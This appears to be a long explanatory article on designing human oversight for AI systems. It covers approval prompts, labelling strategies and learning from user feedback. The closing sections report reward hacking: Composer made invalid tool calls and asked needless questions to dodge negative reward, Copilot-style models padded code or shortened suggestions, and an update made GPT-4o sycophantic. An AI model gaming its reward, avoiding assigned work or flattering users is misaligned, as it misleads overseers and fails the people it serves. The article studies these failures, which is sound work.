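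Users also need separate buttons for refusing an action and refusing a plan. Salerno and colleagues recommend that systems distinguish the two, since a user who refuses one deletion may want a different command or may not want anything deleted. Without that distinction, the agent may find another way to do what the user was trying to prevent.

Long tasks may need further checks along the way. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculate where to put them. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that the first mistake occurs at step *m* is

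*p*ᵐ⁻¹ × (1 − *p*)

At the next check, the user has to find that mistake by inspecting each step since the last check. The agent then redoes everything from the mistake onwards. More checks mean less searching and redoing, but each one takes time.

Suppose a task has ten steps, each 95% likely to succeed. With one check at the end, the agent redoes 2.4 steps on average and the user inspects 2.0 to find the mistake, ignoring any new mistakes in the repeated work. Adding a check after step five lowers these averages to 1.4 and 1.3. If redoing a step takes 30 seconds and inspecting one takes ten, the extra check saves about 36 seconds, so it is worthwhile if doing it takes less time.

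Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule with 48 people on simulated shopping, image editing and cooking game tasks. People finished 13.5% faster than with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred the extra checks. The researchers had planted the agent's mistakes, and users could correct all of them. If nobody can undo an action, a person has to check it before the agent takes it, however long the check takes.

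### Questions with a default answer

Sometimes an agent needs information more than permission. A yes-or-no prompt is a poor way to get it, because the user can only accept or reject the agent's guess. A typed question specifies the type of answer required, such as a number or a choice from a list, and may include a default. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, supports such questions. The user's software displays them as a form, fills in the defaults and checks that the answer matches the required type before returning it.

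For example, the marketplace's agent could ask which listings to hide, with the choices "expired over 90 days ago (1,240 listings)" and "all expired (6,900 listings)". The first would be the default because it hides fewer listings. One coding agent's instructions, reproduced in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026), limit questions to decisions where the answer changes what the agent does next. The instructions rule out questions about choices with a conventional default and facts the agent can look up.

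A default saves time, but people may accept it without thinking. If nobody answers, the agent can reasonably go ahead with the default when the choice is reversible, but it should treat silence as a refusal when the choice is irreversible. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a research agent that follows a similar principle. The agent offers choices with a recommendation and the facts behind it, but never approves high-risk confirmations automatically. It also rejects ambiguous replies, because misreading an answer about an irreversible step does more harm than asking again.

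### When a prompt is worth the interruption

Let *d* be the chance that an action is dangerous, and *r* the chance that the person refuses it if it is. Ignoring harmless actions that the person refuses by mistake, a prompt is worthwhile when

*d* × *r* × (cost of the harm) > cost of the interruption

Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and each interruption costs $0.50. The table uses the results of Anthropic's experiment, alongside a hypothetical careful reviewer who refuses 90% of dangerous actions:

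| Which actions trigger a prompt | Dangerous actions the person refuses | Harm at which a prompt breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| All actions | 13.6% | $3,700 |
| All actions | 90% | $560 |
| Only those the automatic check allows | 5% | $88,000 |
| Only those the automatic check allows | 90% | $5,000 |

The 5% comes from six of 116 commands, so the $88,000 is a rough figure. Even so, asking a person to approve every action that a good automatic check allows is hard to justify for ordinary work. It can make sense for a production database, where one mistake may cost far more, if the person actually reads the prompt.

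People are more likely to read an approval prompt if such prompts are rare and it describes the action's effect. The marketplace's manager can judge "Delete 1,540 listings, including 300 that are still active; no backup exists" but may not be able to judge the command itself. The manager also knows whether anyone meant to remove active listings, the kind of question the automatic check gets wrong.

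Someone also has to be available to answer approval prompts. If an agent works overnight, a prompt at midnight may hold up the task until morning. The company can avoid this by having the agent finish the reversible work first and leave the irreversible steps for a person to approve the next day. If the task can't wait, the company should restrict what the agent can access, because approval prompts offer no protection if nobody reads them.

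## Choosing which examples people should label

In active labelling, an algorithm chooses which examples people label. The labels are used to improve the next model rather than to correct the current one's output. The aim is to reach a given accuracy with fewer labels than a random sample would need. Suppose the marketplace escalates 700 listings a day, which is the cheapest policy when reviewers are wrong on 10% of cases. It could then spend another $50 a day on 100 reviews for labelling, and would have to choose those 100 from thousands of unlabelled listings.

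### The labelling loop

1. People label a starting set and a separate test set, both usually drawn at random.
2. The company trains a model on the starting set.
3. The model scores every example in the unlabelled pool.
4. A selection rule uses the scores to pick a batch.
5. People label the batch, and the company adds it to the training set.
6. The company retrains the model and returns to step 3, until a stopping rule ends the loop.

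The test set has to remain a random sample throughout. Examples chosen for labeling tend to be harder than ordinary ones, so a model's error rate on them is a poor estimate of its error rate in deployment.

The commonest selection rules pick the examples on which the model is least certain, using the same scores as escalation. Least confidence goes by the highest class probability, margin by the gap between the top two, and entropy by how widely the probability is spread. With three classes, they can pick different examples:

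| Class probabilities | 1 − highest probability | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.23 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.57 |

The margin rule picks the listing in the top row, and the other two rules pick the one below it. If the classes are "allowed", "prohibited" and "needs a licence", a label for the top listing would help the model separate two classes it confuses. The model has low confidence in every class for the other listing, perhaps because it is a new kind of product or the photograph is blurred.

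Query by committee looks for disagreement among several models instead. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, trained ten copies of a model on different random resamples of the labelled data. With *C* models, where *P*ᵢ(*j*) is the probability that model *i* gives to class *j* and *P*(*j*) is the average over all the models, one measure of disagreement is

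(1/*C*) Σᵢ Σⱼ *P*ᵢ(*j*) × log₂(*P*ᵢ(*j*) ÷ *P*(*j*))

Suppose two models each give a blurred photograph a 0.5 chance of being prohibited, but give a new style of handbag 0.9 and 0.1. The average is 0.5 for both listings, so the entropy of the average is also the same. The disagreement is 0 for the photograph and 0.53 for the handbag. More labels would probably resolve the uncertainty about the handbag, since models trained on slightly different data gave opposite predictions, but might never resolve it for the photograph. The drawback is having to train several models in every round.

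### Duplicates, outliers and wrong labels

A model that is uncertain about one example is usually uncertain about similar ones. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (Jelenić, Jukić et al., 2023) suggests that this is why entropy sampling tends to select clusters of near-identical examples. If a seller uploads 200 almost identical handbags and the classifier scores them all at about 0.52, an uncertainty rule could fill the whole day's labeling queue with them.

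Diversity-based rules avoid this by choosing a varied batch. They represent each example as a list of numbers, so that similar examples are close together, and pick examples that cover the space. Used alone, these rules waste labels on easy listings that look unusual. Hybrid rules therefore combine uncertainty and diversity. BADGE, a well-known hybrid rule, represents each example by the change it would make to the model's parameters, then picks a varied set of examples with large changes. The marketplace could use a simpler method, which is to take the 1,000 most uncertain listings, sort them into 100 groups of similar ones, and label one from each group.

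Outliers are harder to avoid because they are often both uncertain and varied. *Mind Your Outliers!* (2021) studied models that answer questions about images and found that they could hardly learn from 25–30% of the examples in the pool, yet selection rules kept choosing those examples. Active labelling needed fewer labels than random sampling only after the researchers removed them. A company doesn't know in advance which examples to remove, but it can give labellers a "cannot tell" button and stop selecting listings like the ones they skip.

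Uncertainty rules also lead to more wrong labels, since listings that are hard for the model to classify are often hard for people too. One wrong label can make the model less certain about similar listings, so the rule selects more of them. Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, cite an earlier study in which label errors hurt performance and no selection rule was more resistant to them than the others. They suggest giving labellers clearer guidelines or having several people label each example.

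Selecting some examples at random helps with duplicates and with a model's early errors. The visual interactive learning in Andersen and Maalej's catalogue also helps, because people looking at a plot can see, for example, that 200 points in a clump are the same handbag.

### Starting, batch size and stopping

A model trained on a handful of labels produces poor confidence scores, so choosing examples by those scores can be worse than choosing at random, which is known as the cold-start problem. In *Active Learning for Deep Learning-Based Hemodynamic Parameter Estimation* (2025), which trained a model to estimate properties of blood flow, random selection gave the largest improvement up to 32 labelled examples. The selection rules did better at 64 and 128, and the best of them matched with 64 examples what the others achieved with 128. For a fruit-picking robot in *Learning What Can Be Picked*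 (2026), active labelling generally beat random sampling once the starting set had 30 to 50 examples. The crossover point differs between tasks, and Ghose and Nguyen point out in *On the Fragility of Active Learners for Text Classification* (2024) that nobody can predict it for a new task.

A company can label typical examples until the scores become useful. *Training Ensembles with Inliers and Outliers for Semi-supervised Active Learning* (2023) cites work that recommends labeling varied examples the model is certain about when the budget is small, and varied examples it is uncertain about when the budget is large.

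Rare classes make a cold start worse. If 1% of listings were prohibited, a random starting set of 100 would contain no prohibited listing 37% of the time, and the model would have no examples of violations to learn from. The marketplace should add known violations from its records to the starting set, but not to the test set.

Large batches contain more duplicates, because the model cannot learn from one label before the rule picks the next example. Small batches need more retraining, and labellers may have to wait while it runs. Gonsior and colleagues tried batch sizes from 1 to 100 and found that a batch of 20 gave the most typical results. Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who work on language processing for *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, and more than half of those asked would accept a wait of a day between rounds. The marketplace could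 therefore label 100 listings a day and retrain overnight, as long as the selection rule picks listings that differ from one another.

Most projects stop labeling for practical reasons. Among 33 recent projects in the survey, 39% stopped when the money ran out and 30% stopped after testing the model on examples with trusted labels. Only 12% used a formula designed to decide when to stop.

A better reason to stop is that further labels would cost more than they save. If ten days of labelling cost $500 and raised accuracy by half a percentage point, the classifier would make 50 fewer errors a day before review, and the labels would pay for themselves in two days. Such a gain is hard to measure, because with 1,000 random test listings and an error rate of 4.2%, the margin of error is about 1.2 percentage points either way. Testing successive models on the same listings narrows the margin for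 the difference between them, but the company should still look at the trend over several rounds before it stops.

### Measuring agreement between labellers

No selection rule can make up for labels that depend on who happened to be working. The standard check is double labelling, in which two people label the same examples without seeing each other's answers. Suppose they label 100 listings:

| | Labeller B: prohibited | Labeller B: allowed |
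|---|---|---|
| **Labeller A: prohibited** | 20 | 10 |
| **Labeller A: allowed** | 5 | 65 |

They agree on 85 listings, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. A marks 30% as prohibited and B marks 25%. If they chose independently at those rates, they would both answer "prohibited" on 7.5% of listings (0.30 × 0.25) and "allowed" on 52.5% (0.70 × 0.75), so they would agree on 60%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining agreement that they achieve:

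kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 0.625

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa depends on how common each class is. If the labellers still disagreed on the same 15 listings but both answered "prohibited" on only 2 and "allowed" on 83, they would agree 85% of the time, but kappa would fall to 0.13. Comparing kappas between datasets with different class balances can therefore mislead. A high kappa also doesn't show that the labels are correct, because two people who have only the same four photographs can agree on a wrong answer.

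Someone then has to settle the disagreements, a step called adjudication. A senior reviewer could decide the 15 disputed listings, ideally without knowing who gave which answer, and write down the reason for each decision. Labelling 100 listings this way takes 215 reviews and costs $107.50 instead of $50, if the senior reviewer is paid at the same rate. This process makes sense for the whole test set, where every wrong label distorts the measurement, and for a small random share of the training set.

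Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, divided their labels in a similar way. They wanted to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. Three or six people labelled each of 1,200 test comments, and one person labelled each of 3,800 training comments. The researchers used the majority label for each test comment, and an expert independently checked 120 of these comments. The expert agreed with the majority on 88.3% of them (kappa 0.73), and on 96.3% of those where the labellers were unanimous. Unanimity was therefore a useful sign of a reliable label, and a company with little expert time could use it on the comments the labellers disagreed on.

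### Google's test on unsafe advertisements

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how Google used active labelling to train models to recognise advertisements that break its policies, such as clickbait. Fewer than 1% of the advertisements in ordinary traffic are clickbait, so random sampling finds hardly any.

In this method, a language model first labels a large set of advertisements from a written description of clickbait. An algorithm then clusters similar advertisements within each label, "clickbait" and "benign". Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the model may have trouble telling the two apart. The algorithm finds pairs of very similar advertisements with different labels in these overlaps and sends them to experts. If there are too many pairs, it prioritises those that cover a wider range of advertisements.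 This makes it a hybrid rule, because it selects pairs that are both hard to label and varied.

The company uses some of the expert labels for training and keeps the rest for testing. It repeats the process until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or stops improving. In the experiments, every model stopped improving after five or six rounds, before reaching that level of agreement.

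The comparison was with models trained on about 100,000 labels from crowdworkers. The models trained on expert labels used about 250 for the harder task and 400 to 450 for the easier one. The table gives each model's agreement with the experts, measured by kappa:

| Task | Model size (parameters) | 100,000 crowd labels | 250–450 chosen expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 1.8 billion | 0.24 | 0.25 |
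| Easier | 3.25 billion | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Harder | 1.8 billion | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Harder | 3.25 billion | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The larger model improved a lot, while the smaller one did about as well with far fewer labels. Neither came close to the experts, whose agreement with each other was 0.81 on the easier task and 0.78 on the harder one.

These results do not show how much of the improvement came from choosing the examples. Label quality also changed, since the crowdworkers' agreement with the experts was only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. The class balance changed as well. About 5% of the crowd-labelled advertisements broke the policy, compared with about 40% of the chosen ones. The test advertisements also came from the selection process, so the models trained on chosen examples had been trained on the same kind of case. To isolate the effect of selection, Google would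 have had to train a model on the same number of expert-labelled advertisements, drawn at random but with the same class balance.

Counting the labels needed for testing also reduces the savings. Experts labelled a further 150 to 250 advertisements for testing, and two experts rated each one. The easier task took about 1,300 expert judgements in total. If each cost $5, they would cost $6,500, still much less than the $50,000 for 100,000 labels at the marketplace's rate of $0.50.

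Krause and Chang report that the method reliably beat crowd labels only when expert agreement was above 0.8. A company that used the same selection method but sent the confusing pairs to hurried crowdworkers would probably get worse results than it expected.

### Labels from a language model

A large, expensive language model can also replace human labellers and produce the labels for training a small, cheap model. Luccioli, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) tested this at the US Federal Reserve in *LLM on a Budget*. A Google model with 27 billion parameters sorted public comments on the Fed's rules by type of author, and news headlines by whether they suggested the economy was growing. The researchers then trained five kinds of small model on its labels.

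Their selection rule combines uncertainty with chance. It draws an example at random and selects it for labelling with probability

1 − highest class probability

An example on which the small model is 97% confident has a 3% chance of selection, and one at 52% has a 48% chance. Selecting some high-confidence examples helps catch cases where the small model is confident but wrong. The rule is also fast because it doesn't score the whole pool. For one model, it accepted 18.2% of examples, so filling a batch of 25 meant scoring about 137 comments instead of all 125,179.

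On the public comments, three of the small models needed far fewer labels to reach 90% accuracy:

| Small model | Labels needed, uncertainty with chance | Labels needed, random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 875 | 2,075 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 1,825 | More than 6,275 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 2,250 | More than 6,275 |

The fourth model, a random forest, gained little or nothing on this measure. But it reached 80% balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, with 1,200 labels instead of more than 6,275. The fifth, a small neural language model called DistilBERT, typically needed only 10–20% fewer labels, and that figure comes from a single run. Luccioli and colleagues suggest that it gained less because its confidence scores were less reliable and it already learned well from random examples.

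The comparison favours the new rule somewhat, because the researchers picked accuracy targets that it could reach within the budget. They also aimed to reproduce the large model's labels, so a small model that copied the large model's mistakes could still score well.

When a language model supplies the labels, they may be so cheap that choosing examples carefully isn't worthwhile. Hakimi and colleagues paid about $0.001 per comment for labels from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, compared with $0.083 for human ones. At that price, the 4,450 labels that selection saved for the gradient-boosted trees would be worth about $4.50. After spending $6 on filtering, they had GPT-5.2 label the whole pool of 25,974 comments for $28. For three of the four language models they used as starting points, classifiers trained on nearly all of these labels outperformed those trained on 3,800 human labels, which cost $316.

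Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's cheap labels were more often confident when they were wrong, which makes their mistakes harder to catch by escalating uncertain cases. Of their mistakes, 11–30% had a confidence above 0.9, compared with 2–14% for classifiers trained on human labels. A marketplace that trained its classifier on GPT-5.2's labels could make fewer errors overall but send a smaller share of them to reviewers.

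Language models also make systematic mistakes that more labels won't remove. GPT-5.2 and the other model in the study both labelled far more comments about border control as hostile than people did. *Next Generation Active Learning* (2026) reports that labels from language models are often not good enough for real applications, but that combining several models brought performance close to that of human labels. If the models share a mistake, combining them won't correct it, so people still have to label the test set.

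### How often random sampling does as well

The evidence that choosing examples beats random sampling is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. Ghose and Nguyen tested four selection rules and random sampling on five text classification datasets, with seven kinds of model and two batch sizes. In 51.8% of comparisons, the chosen examples produced a worse model than the same number of random ones. In the rest, the average improvement was only 0.89%. Results varied most at low label counts, where a company most needs the help, and by 5,000 labels the methods performed almost equally.

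Results were better with RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model that the researchers fine-tuned in full for each task. Chosen examples did worse in only 7.7% of those comparisons, though the average gain was still about 1%. It's still unclear which models benefit, since DistilBERT, a similar model, gained least in the Federal Reserve study.

Gonsior and colleagues ran the largest benchmark so far, with about 4.6 million combinations of dataset, selection rule, model and other settings. Only margin rules outperformed random sampling overall, and on most datasets the rules differed by less than one percent. The benchmark used small, conventional models, so the ranking may not hold for large language models. In a study of environmental sound recordings cited in *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), however, margin was the only one of seven rules that never beat random sampling.

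The benchmark also helps explain why the literature is so contradictory. When Gonsior and colleagues ranked the rules using subsets of their own results, the rankings varied widely until a subset had about 2,000 combinations, and several published comparisons used fewer. Software also matters, since results from two implementations of the same rule had a correlation of only 44.5%.

Hakimi and colleagues found no rule for choosing which TikTok comments to label that reliably beat random sampling, though entropy sampling came close. With 530 human labels, it beat random sampling on all four starting models, by 0.002 to 0.026 in F1 score averaged over the two classes. With GPT-5.2's labels, it trailed random sampling on one of them by 0.026. The researchers had already filtered the pool to comments about immigration, which may have reduced the benefit of using a selection rule.

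Studies that favour active labelling often make weaker comparisons. In *An Active Learning Framework for Data-Efficient, Human-in-the-Loop Enzyme Function Prediction* (2026), models trained on chosen examples came close to models trained in the standard way on much more data. This shows that the full dataset was larger than necessary, but random examples might have worked equally well. *From orbital analysis to active learning* (2025) tested six rules for choosing examples against random sampling in predicting the properties of light-emitting molecules. The best rule had an average error of 0.069 electronvolts, against 0.072 for random sampling, a difference smaller than the 0.005 by which the random result varied.

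People who have used active labelling are more positive. In the survey by Romberg and colleagues, 28 of the 33 people who described a recent project said they would use it again, and about two-thirds considered it effective. But the researchers recruited partly by writing to 601 people who had published papers on the method, and a successful project doesn't show that labelling randomly chosen examples would have failed. Among respondents who had chosen not to use active labelling, 49% cited a lack of expertise and 37% cited the work of setting it up.

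### Labels that outlast the model

Companies replace models more often than they replace labelled data, and examples that were informative for one model may not suit its successor. Lowell and colleagues found this problem with film reviews, where one neural network was 67.2% accurate when trained on random examples, but only 65.1% and 65.8% accurate when trained on the same number of examples chosen by two other kinds of model. When the task was to find names in text, however, examples chosen by a different model were usually a little better than random ones.

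Later work with pre-trained language models is more encouraging. Jelenić and colleagues tested 72 combinations of dataset, selection rule, and old and new model. The transferred examples were better than random ones in 40 cases, worse in 17 and not clearly different in 15. When the early rounds, before the training set had 500 labels, were left out, the transferred examples were better in 56 cases and worse in five. Over the full run, examples chosen by the BADGE selection rule beat random ones in 20 of 24 cases, while those chosen by entropy did so in 10 of 24. The researchers attribute this to BADGE sampling along the whole boundary between classes, which different models place in roughly the same position, while entropy concentrates on patches that depend more on the particular model.

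The risk remains even when the models are similar. *Towards Computationally Feasible Deep Active Learning* (2022) found that BERT and ELECTRA, two language models of similar size, could not substitute for each other in choosing training examples. A marketplace that expects to change models within a year should use a hybrid rule and randomly select a good share of the examples it labels.

### What to try before active labelling

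If labellers disagree, the first step should be to write better guidelines. In an early trial by Hakimi and colleagues, people answered a single question about whether a comment was hostile to immigrants, and their agreement was only 0.175 on a version of kappa for several labellers. The researchers then asked separately whether the comment mentions immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively. Agreement was then moderate, at 0.43 to 0.49 on a related measure. The same change also helped when GPT-5.2 did the labelling. Classifiers trained on 3,800 of its labels scored 0.018 to 0.050 higher in F1 with the two-question version, for all four starting models. The marketplace could likewise replace "Is this a prohibited drug?" with "Is this a medicine?" and "Does it need a prescription?", at almost no cost.

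The next thing to try is prompting a large model with those guidelines. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, measured how many labels a small model needed to match a larger one that had only instructions. It took 30 to 40 labels on tasks with four or more classes, but 350 on three yes-or-no tasks and 4,250 on a fourth. The study's large models date from 2024 or earlier, so a small model would probably need more labels to match a current one. Classifying 10,000 listings a day at $0.001 each would cost $10 a day, although listings with photographs would cost more than short comments. Training a small model is still worthwhile if the prompted model is too slow or expensive, or if it keeps making mistakes that better instructions don't fix.

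If the company does need labels, choosing examples at random is the sensible default when labels are cheap. Suppose active labelling could halve the number needed from 2,000 to 1,000. At $0.50 a label, the marketplace would save $500, which might not cover the engineer's time. If each label cost $50 because the marketplace had to buy a handbag and have an expert examine it, the saving would be $50,000.

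Active labelling also has a clear advantage when the important class is rare. If 1% of listings were prohibited, 500 randomly chosen listings would include about five prohibited ones. A selection process that matched the 40% rate in Google's chosen data would find 200. But such a process can only find violations that resemble something the model already recognises, so a new kind of fake is more likely to turn up in a random sample or a buyer's complaint.

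A company can test the method by labelling 500 listings chosen by the rule and 500 chosen at random, training a model on each set, and comparing the two models on the same random test set. Lowell and colleagues object that such a trial uses up the labels that active labelling was supposed to save. This objection is strong for a small project, which should pick one approach without running the trial. But for a marketplace that will be labelling listings for years, the 500 random labels cost $250 and remain useful whichever model it trains next.

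## Learning from what users accept and reject

The marketplace pays reviewers for every label, but users react to a model's outputs for free. Suppose the marketplace adds a language model that drafts listing descriptions for sellers. A seller can accept a draft, change a few words, ask for another, or ignore it and keep typing. The marketplace can learn from these accept/reject signals, but a seller may accept a draft without checking it.

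### What each signal reveals

| Signal | What it suggests | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rating, such as a thumbs up | The user liked or disliked the output | Few people rate, and they may be rating the tone |
| Acceptance | The output looked good enough to use | The user may not have checked it |
| Edit | Which part was wrong or unwanted | The user may have changed their mind |
| Later deletion | The output didn't last | It arrives late, and plans change |
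| Repeated request or complaint | The first answer didn't do the job | The user may just want to compare versions |
| Silence | Very little | The user may be satisfied, busy or gone |

Users rarely rate a chatbot's replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that users of Meta's chatbot added a heart to only about 0.1% of replies. When the share of replies a user hearted on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that they were still active in the second week were 8% higher. This is a correlation, and people who already like a product may be more likely both to click hearts and to come back.

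Rejections are common but hard to interpret. The coding assistant GitHub Copilot shows suggested code in grey at the cursor, and a programmer rejects it by continuing to type. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024) asked 21 programmers to review their sessions and say what they had been doing at each point. A model given this information predicted acceptance correctly 83.6% of the time, compared with 61.9% without it. A rejection may therefore mean only that the programmer was thinking about something else.

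Edits are more informative than rejections. If a seller changes "leather" to "imitation leather", the company learns the right answer, whereas rejecting the draft would only rule out one wrong answer.

### Reactions as labels

The simplest use of these signals is as training labels. When a classifier has only two classes, a reviewer who rejects its answer also supplies the correct one. With generated text, the company usually has many separate yes-or-no reactions to different drafts. Many training methods can't use these directly because they need pairs of outputs for the same request, with a record of which one a person preferred.

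Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced a training objective for unpaired feedback. They named it Kahneman-Tversky optimisation after the psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses. For each output, let

*r* = log(new model's probability of the output ÷ original model's probability of it)

and let *z* be the average of *r* over the new model's own outputs, which measures how far the model has moved overall. The losses are

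accepted output: λ₁ × (1 − σ(β(*r* − *z*)))

rejected output: λ₂ × (1 − σ(β(*z* − *r*)))

The function σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how quickly it levels off. Training makes accepted outputs more likely than before and rejected outputs less likely, relative to how much the model has changed overall. The method roughly estimates *z* by pairing requests with outputs from other requests.

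The weights λ₁ and λ₂ correct for an imbalance between the numbers of accepted and rejected outputs. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that the product of λ₁ and the number of accepted outputs is 1 to 1.5 times the product of λ₂ and the number of rejected outputs. If sellers accepted 900 drafts and rejected 100, the company could set λ₁ to 1 and λ₂ between 6 and 9.

The curve σ is nearly flat at its ends, so an example that strongly contradicts the model has little effect. At β(*r* − *z*) = −5, an accepted output changes the model about a fortieth as much as it would at 0. This limits the damage from accidental clicks, but correct feedback that is hard to learn may also have little effect.

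KTO matched or outperformed a leading method for learning from paired preferences on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one test on school mathematics problems, accuracy was 53.5% with KTO and 40.0% with the paired method. Most of the feedback came from research datasets of preferences, which the researchers split into single examples, so the results don't show how well KTO would work with careless clicks from real users.

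Training data also need to include what people didn't want. GitHub first trained a model on finished code changes to predict a programmer's next edit. Finished changes leave out abandoned edits and moments when the right action was to do nothing, and the model did worse than an ordinary language model. Training on recordings of volunteers' editing sessions worked much better.

### Reactions as a filter

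A company can also use past reactions to decide which outputs to show. Mozannar and colleagues derive when a code suggestion saves time. Showing one costs the time to check it, plus any wait while the system generates it. If the programmer accepts it, they edit it instead of writing the code themselves. The suggestion is therefore worth showing only if the chance of acceptance is above

(checking time + waiting time) ÷ (writing time − editing time)

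If there is no wait, checking the suggestion takes 4 seconds, editing it takes 10, and writing the code would take 30, then the cut-off is 4 ÷ (30 − 10), or 20%. In practice, these times were too hard to predict, so the researchers predicted only the chance of acceptance.

"When to Show a Suggestion?" describes a filter that hides Copilot suggestions programmers would probably reject. It uses two weeks of records from 535 programmers at Microsoft, who saw 168,807 suggestions and accepted about a fifth. Before Copilot generates a suggestion, one model predicts from the code and the programmer's recent actions whether it would be accepted. If that prediction is too uncertain, Copilot generates the suggestion and a second model takes it into account as well. On held-out data, the filter could hide 25.3% of suggestions, 94.7% of which programmers had rejected. Copilot could have skipped generating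 about half of the hidden suggestions.

A stricter filter could hide 52.9% of suggestions, of which users would have rejected 91.3%. The paper calculates that this would raise the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 45.6%, but its formula subtracts too few accepted suggestions. Of every 100 suggestions, programmers accept 22.5, and the filter would hide 4.6 of those. That leaves 17.9 accepted suggestions among the 47.1 still shown, or 38%. The filter would therefore hide a fifth of the suggestions programmers would have accepted, and even the milder filter would hide about 6% of them.

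The test was retrospective, so it can't show whether programmers would work faster. It also treated every rejected suggestion as useless, although a programmer may get an idea from one. Once a filter is running, the company gets no reactions to the suggestions the filter hides.

### Reactions as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and learns to get higher rewards. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how Cursor used this method in 2025 to train Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next change and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor trained Tab itself to make fewer bad suggestions instead of adding a separate filter, which it had considered. An earlier version of Copilot used such a filter to skip suggestions that scored below 15%.

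They used a policy-gradient method. A policy gives each possible action a probability, and here the actions are the possible suggestions and showing nothing. The model acts with some randomness, and the training procedure then changes its parameters in the direction of

average of (reward × gradient of log *p*(action))

The gradient is the direction that makes the action more likely. A positive reward moves the parameters that way, a negative reward moves them the opposite way, and a larger reward moves them further.

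In Cursor's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is therefore positive only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. If programmers accept 40 of 100 similar suggestions, the total reward is 30 − 15 = 15, and the model learns to make more of them. If they accept only 10, the total is 7.5 − 22.5 = −15, and the model learns to make fewer. For any other cut-off *t*, the rewards would be 1 − *t* for an accepted suggestion and −*t* for a rejected one. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion.

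The average has to come from the current model's own actions, so records from an older version soon go out of date. Cursor therefore releases new versions throughout the day. It takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release one and collect the data for the next step.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying the two changes (0.79 × 1.28) gives about 1% more accepted suggestions in total. The same calculation is useful for three releases of GitHub's model for predicting edits:

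| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

Only the April release gave programmers much more that they wanted to use. The other releases mainly reduced interruptions. Both are improvements, but readers can't tell from an acceptance rate alone which one occurred.

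### How models game acceptance

A model can also earn more reward without becoming more useful, which is called reward hacking. Mozannar and colleagues suspected that rewarding acceptance would favour short suggestions, because the first line of a solution is more likely to be right than the whole solution. They took correct solutions to 164 programming problems and used a model trained on Copilot's records to score every possible opening of each one. When the prompt included some of the solution, the highest-scoring opening fell within the first fifth of the code for more than 60 problems, and it was a single token for at least 40.

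GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports the same problem in Copilot itself. Its developers had aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, which could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. They also began to measure how many accepted characters stayed in the code. An early attempt at reinforcement learning then overcorrected by padding the code with comments, so they added a penalty for unnecessary ones.

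Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor extended its method in 2026 to Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks and so has more ways to game a reward. Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and can release a new version about every five hours. In a test on live users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

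Composer found two loopholes in its reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask needless questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Its rate of editing fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

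The second loophole resembles Tab's reward of zero for showing nothing. That reward is sensible for a model whose suggestions interrupt people while they type, but it gives an agent an incentive to avoid a job someone has asked it to do.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch, because people trying to get work done won't tolerate them. But Cursor noticed the needless questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code. The argument also holds only if users dislike what the model learns to do.

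### Training on approval

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and had to withdraw it even though many users liked it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

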